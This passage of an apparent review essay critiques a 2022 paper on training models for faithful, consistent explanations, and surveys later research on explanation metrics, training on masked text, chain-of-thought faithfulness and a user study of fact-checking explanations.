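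The added objectives lowered the claim-only score, and the authors conclude that the objectives made the model rely more on the document. Their strongest evidence on FEVER is data consistency, where F1 fell from 75.6 to 68.2. But accuracy barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.6%, which is incompatible with the drop in F1. With two equally common labels, macro F1 is lowest when the model makes all its mistakes on one of them. At 75.6% accuracy, the F1 scores for the two labels would then be about 80 and 68, averaging 74. An F1 of 68.2 would require an accuracy of 71% or less.

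At least one of the numbers must therefore be wrong, and both also appear in the version Atanasova and colleagues published at AAAI. If the accuracy figure is right, data consistency barely reduced claim-only bias.

The other versions scored between 73.2 and 73.5 on FEVER. A fall of about two points is larger than the spread between seeds, though confidence indication also lowered the score by 1.4 points when the model had the article. On MultiRC, data consistency lowered the score from 59.4 to 54.5, and confidence indication lowered it to 49.7. These results fit the paper's interpretation better. With all three objectives, the score was 59.0, nearly the same as the supervised model's. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that training on the properties jointly reduces this bias.

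Even a real fall in score would be ambiguous, because none of the models trained on inputs without a document, and a lower score could mean that a model performs worse on unfamiliar inputs. Changing the evidence is a better test than removing it, and Schuster and colleagues had already built a test set that does this. For example, it pairs the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers once with evidence that he played for them for 13 seasons, and once with invented evidence that he only ever played for the Giants. The correct label changes while the claim stays the same, so guessing from the claim alone is right exactly half the time. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs and 58.3% on the newly written ones.

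Glockner and colleagues' model had a label F1 of 67.8 on this test set, against 64.5 for plain BERT. Atanasova and colleagues did not test theirs on it. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, tested a direct remedy by training BERT further on about 700 such examples. Its accuracy on other examples of the same kind rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. With a penalty on changing the most important parameters, accuracy on ordinary claims fell only to 82.2%.

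### Training without human rationales

In another experiment, Atanasova and colleagues removed the explanation loss, so the model was trained without human rationales. Explanation F1 on FEVER fell from 93.9 to 56.1. Adding all three objectives raised it only to 57.3. Adding data consistency alone lowered it to 46.9, and adding faithfulness alone lowered it to 51.6. If the score includes credit for leaving out irrelevant sentences, 56.1 means the model chose a correct sentence for only about one claim in five.

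Atanasova and colleagues attribute this to joint encoding, which spreads information across the sentences, so that without human rationales little in training leads the model to score one sentence above the rest. The poor result for data consistency fits this explanation, because giving every sentence the same score trivially satisfies that objective.

On film reviews, adding the faithfulness objective raised explanation F1 from 50.0 to 64.6 without human rationales, which closes about 60% of the gap to the supervised model's 73.8. On MultiRC, using all three objectives raised the score from 34.8 to 37.4, but this means little because results varied by 7.6 points between seeds.

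Atanasova and colleagues conclude that models need human rationales to make the right predictions for the right reasons. On FEVER, this holds only for their own model design. Glockner and colleagues, whose model encodes each sentence separately, reached an explanation F1 of 83.8 and a label F1 of 90.6 on FEVER without human rationales. Their approach did much worse on MultiRC (27.5) and film reviews (40.4), so the conclusion has more support on those two datasets.

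The experiment also measures only agreement with annotators, which the 2020 study had shown to be a poor substitute for faithfulness. If a model has learned to use the wrong sentences, a faithful explanation should select those sentences, and it would score badly here. The paper doesn't report sufficiency or completeness for the models trained without human rationales, so their explanations may have been more faithful than the supervised model's, or less.

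## Later evidence on measuring, optimising and using explanations

Atanasova and colleagues trained their model on a faithfulness test and then evaluated it with nearly the same test. This works if a better score means a more faithful explanation, and if that remains true after a model has been trained to improve the score.

### Better scores for the same explanations

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to DeYoung and colleagues' confidence-based measures of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher scores are better on both measures.

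Their method works because a text with most of its words missing looks very different from an ordinary text. They trained a second BERT to detect whether an input is an original text, an explanation on its own, or a text without its explanation. The ordinary classifier labels original texts as usual. For an explanation on its own, the system reports a confidence of 1 in the label, and for a text without its explanation it reports 0. In the earlier example, where removing the explanation lowered the confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the detector would raise comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing the explanation.

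The table gives scores without and with the detector. The explanation is always 10% of the words, chosen either by LIME or at random.

| Dataset | Choice of words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | LIME | .09 → .91 | −.23 → −.06 | 90.7 → 90.0 |
| FEVER | Random | .04 → .91 | −.24 → −.15 | 90.7 → 90.0 |
| MultiRC | LIME | .31 → .77 | −.23 → −.04 | 71.4 → 71.0 |
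| MultiRC | Random | .10 → .75 | −.39 → −.29 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Film reviews | LIME | .38 → .82 | −.01 → .00 | 92.4 → 92.4 |

With the detector, random words score far higher on comprehensiveness than LIME's words do without it, even though random words cannot reflect anything about a model. The small losses in label F1 presumably come from original texts that the detector misclassified as altered.

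The 2022 model probably did not learn this trick. The trick would have pushed its completeness score on FEVER towards zero, but faithfulness training barely lowered that score. In addition, REINFORCE adjusts the sentence scores without directly rewarding the network for changing its labels on masked text. Still, the result means the rise in sufficiency on FEVER is weak evidence of better explanations.

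Hsia and colleagues argue that benchmarks exist to be optimised, so scores on a good one should improve only when the technology does, as happened with error rates in image recognition. This is their answer to the possible objection that the detector is a cheat. The standard is demanding for comparing techniques on one fixed model, as the 2020 study did, but it seems fair for a training objective.

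Researchers still use both measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to test how removing attention layers from a language model affects its explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Training on masked text

The 2022 faithfulness test also assumes that a model's behaviour on masked text shows how it handles intact text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that a model not trained on masked text has not learned how to label it, so its predictions there depend partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking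 the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in training, yet the word's importance is calculated from the model's prediction for that token.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a masked copy of every text to the training data, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words left. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and made models up to 22.9 points more robust to masking. It also lowered comprehensiveness scores. On FEVER, LIME's fell from 33.9 to 22.1 out of 100, while its sufficiency hardly changed. They infer that high scores had been easier to reach because masked text was unlike the models' training data.

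The fall may have another cause. They never mask the claim in FEVER, so their training rewards the right label even when the model sees the whole claim and only fragments of the evidence. This could teach a model to guess from the claim, and such a model would lose little confidence when the evidence was removed. The training might then worsen the claim-only bias that Atanasova and colleagues hoped to reduce.

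Even without this side effect, training on masked text is not enough. Hsia and colleagues examined EVAL-X, an earlier method in which a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, tries to predict the correct label from the explanation alone. As the explanation for each film review, they selected the ten words in the review most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier had given. Any classifier that gave the same label would have received the same explanation, whatever its reasons. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy from these words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test. With 100 words it reached 92.4%.

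Training on masked text therefore answers much of the objection from Hase and colleagues, but an explanation can still reveal the label without being the reason the model chose it. The same could happen with the 2022 model. A sentence calling a film a masterpiece is sufficient to predict "positive" even if the model relied on something else.

### A revised list of properties

Atanasova and colleagues assumed in 2022 that faithfulness, data consistency and confidence indication were the right properties to train. Only faithfulness was still on the list when Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations again. That study appeared at the language-processing conference NAACL in 2025. It keeps human agreement from the 2020 list, drops confidence indication and both kinds of consistency,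 and adds two properties:

- Simulatability is how much an explanation helps another model to predict the first model's labels. Atanasova and colleagues had suggested a similar test in 2022 as future work.
- Complexity is how evenly importance is spread over the parts of an explanation. Lower is better, because an explanation with a few clearly dominant parts should be easier to understand.

They chose the four properties because they were the most widely used, so the change is not evidence against the ones they dropped.

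The study compares three types of explanation. For the claim about the Harlow Bridge, a single-word explanation might highlight "1951". A word-pair explanation might link "before" in the claim to "1951" in the passage, and a phrase-pair explanation might link "opened before the Second World War" to "the first cars crossed in 1951". The researchers made 12 comparisons, producing each type with three techniques, for two models (BERT and the similar-sized BART) and on two datasets (FEVER and the sentence-pair dataset SNLI). They allowed each type the same number of words because phrase pairs would otherwise have an advantage.

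Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons, and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven and single words in three, although on FEVER neither kind of pair clearly beat randomly chosen words. Phrase pairs were best for simulatability in nine comparisons, improving the second model's predictions by up to 7.9 F1 points. Both kinds of pair agreed with human annotations better than single words did. Phrase pairs and single words were about equal on complexity, and both were better than word pairs.

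Sun and colleagues conclude that phrase pairs are best on most properties, but they also find a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement. This matters for the 2022 model, which trains on both human rationales and a faithfulness reward. The trade-off is a reason not to expect comprehensiveness and human agreement to improve together, though it appeared between types of explanation and so doesn't rule out one model learning both.

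The simulatability result should be interpreted with some caution. The second model has the same architecture as the first and receives the explanations during both training and testing. The ten-word trick with EVAL-X also suggests that highlights can leak the label, since the choice of words may itself reveal it, although Sun and colleagues say this can't happen because highlights add no information to the input.

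A more direct test of explanations uses cases where the source of the model's answer is known. Sun (2026) describes one in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that Augenstein and Atanasova supervised. Suppose a language model would answer "Havana" from memory, but is given a passage that says "Accra". If it then answers "Accra", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that word. On four datasets and five models, widely used techniques, including gradient-based ones, were poor at identifying what the model had used. Gradient techniques had done best overall in the 2020 study. Although the models and tasks are different, success on the 2020 measures evidently doesn't guarantee success on this test.

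### Training for one kind of faithfulness and testing for another

If the faithfulness objective made the 2022 model more faithful in general, the model should also improve on faithfulness tests it was not trained for. Atanasova and colleagues did not check this. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked it for a different kind of explanation, chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Atanasova and Augenstein are among the co-authors.

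They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. They test contextual faithfulness mostly by altering the written reasoning and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with dots or inserting a mistake should reduce that confidence if the model relied on its reasoning, while paraphrasing it should make no difference. A fifth measure compares the input words that influence the reasoning with those that influence the answer. The 2022 reward is closer to contextual faithfulness, since it alters text and does not change the network.

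To test parametric faithfulness, they train the network to unlearn the content of one reasoning step, then ask the question again, and repeat this for every step. The score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.

For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful one. They ran the experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

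Improving either contextual or parametric faithfulness usually improved the other. Training on a contextual measure raised parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric measure raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target.

Their counts support this only weakly. The count of 23 out of 25 leaves out one version of Llama, for which four of the five contextual scores fell. With it included, the count over both datasets is 48 out of 60, or 80%, slightly less than the 83% in the other direction.

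Gains carried over less reliably among the four contextual measures that alter the reasoning. Training on one of them raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, compared with about 36 expected by chance. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in eight of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because paraphrasing rewards an answer that stays the same, while the other three measures reward one that changes. A model that became more sensitive to any alteration would improve on those three and get worse on paraphrasing.

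Something similar happened when they merged two versions of Llama, one trained on shortened reasoning and the other on dots. The score for shortened reasoning rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the paraphrasing score moved further from its ideal of zero, from −0.02 to −0.04. The 2022 model with all three objectives may face a similar conflict, because data consistency rewards stability while the completeness part of the faithfulness reward requires the label to change. This can't be confirmed without the model's scores on the individual properties.

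Most of the gains were small. Training Qwen directly on the parametric measure raised the share of steps that mattered on OpenBookQA from 14% to about 22%. Accuracy rose in every case on OpenBookQA, by six to eight points on average, and hardly changed on average on LogiQA.

It is also uncertain what the parametric measure captures. Sun cites a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. Some answers may therefore change because unlearning damages the network rather than because the step mattered. Sun and colleagues say that no gold standard exists and that they measured only how far the tests agree. The agreement is mildly encouraging for the 2022 approach, though it was found in much larger models that write their explanations instead of selecting sentences.

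### What people do with explanations

Atanasova and colleagues justified their work partly by its value to users but ran no user study. In *Show me the evidence* (FAccT 2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, including Augenstein, tested how explanations affect people who check an AI system's fact-checking verdicts.

The 208 participants, recruited online, each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a verdict of true or false from the language model Qwen 2.5, along with its certainty as a percentage. They could open two evidence documents and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong, and half came with a certainty below 50%.

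One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty that pointed to agreements and conflicts between the claim and the evidence. The third group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

| Share of cases or participants (%) | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71.4 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
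| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Reported using the evidence | 64.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Reported using the explanation | 59.5 | 61.4 | 34.4 |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 55 | 57 | 83 |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People still rated both kinds as more helpful than the restatement, at 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging explanations by people's opinions of them. People who received explanations did open fewer documents.

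Warren and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. All three groups also had the evidence, which may have made up for a poor or missing explanation. Because no group went without the evidence, the study can't show how much it improved decisions. But people used the evidence a great deal when it was one click away, and only three participants never opened a document.

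This somewhat supports the 2022 paper's use of sentences from the evidence as explanations. But Warren and colleagues offered people whole documents, and did not test whether a few selected sentences would help as much or lead people to overlook the rest.

The study is also relevant to confidence indication. People used the verdict in 62.6% of cases when the model's certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, so they take confidence into account. But the screen already showed them the model's certainty, and explaining the uncertainty in words brought no measurable further benefit. An explanation that lets users infer the model's confidence may therefore add little if the system can display the number.

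### The group's view in 2026

In the concluding chapter of the thesis, Sun writes that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard, and that a model may not have a single line of reasoning that a text could reproduce. Sun favours standards that state what each measure captures and where it fails over a search for one universal score. This is more cautious than the 2022 paper, which treated a better score on a single test as greater faithfulness.

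The thesis also treats the tension between faithfulness and plausibility as unsolved. The same tension appeared in Sun's work on CLUE, the method used for the uncertainty explanations in the user study. One version of CLUE stays closer to the parts of the input that influenced the model and scores higher on faithfulness, but people found the other version more helpful.

Sun therefore recommends testing the same explanations for both faithfulness and usefulness. Warren and colleagues did not measure the faithfulness of the explanations they showed participants, and they slightly edited the wording, so we can't tell from the participants' decisions whether more faithful explanations are more useful.
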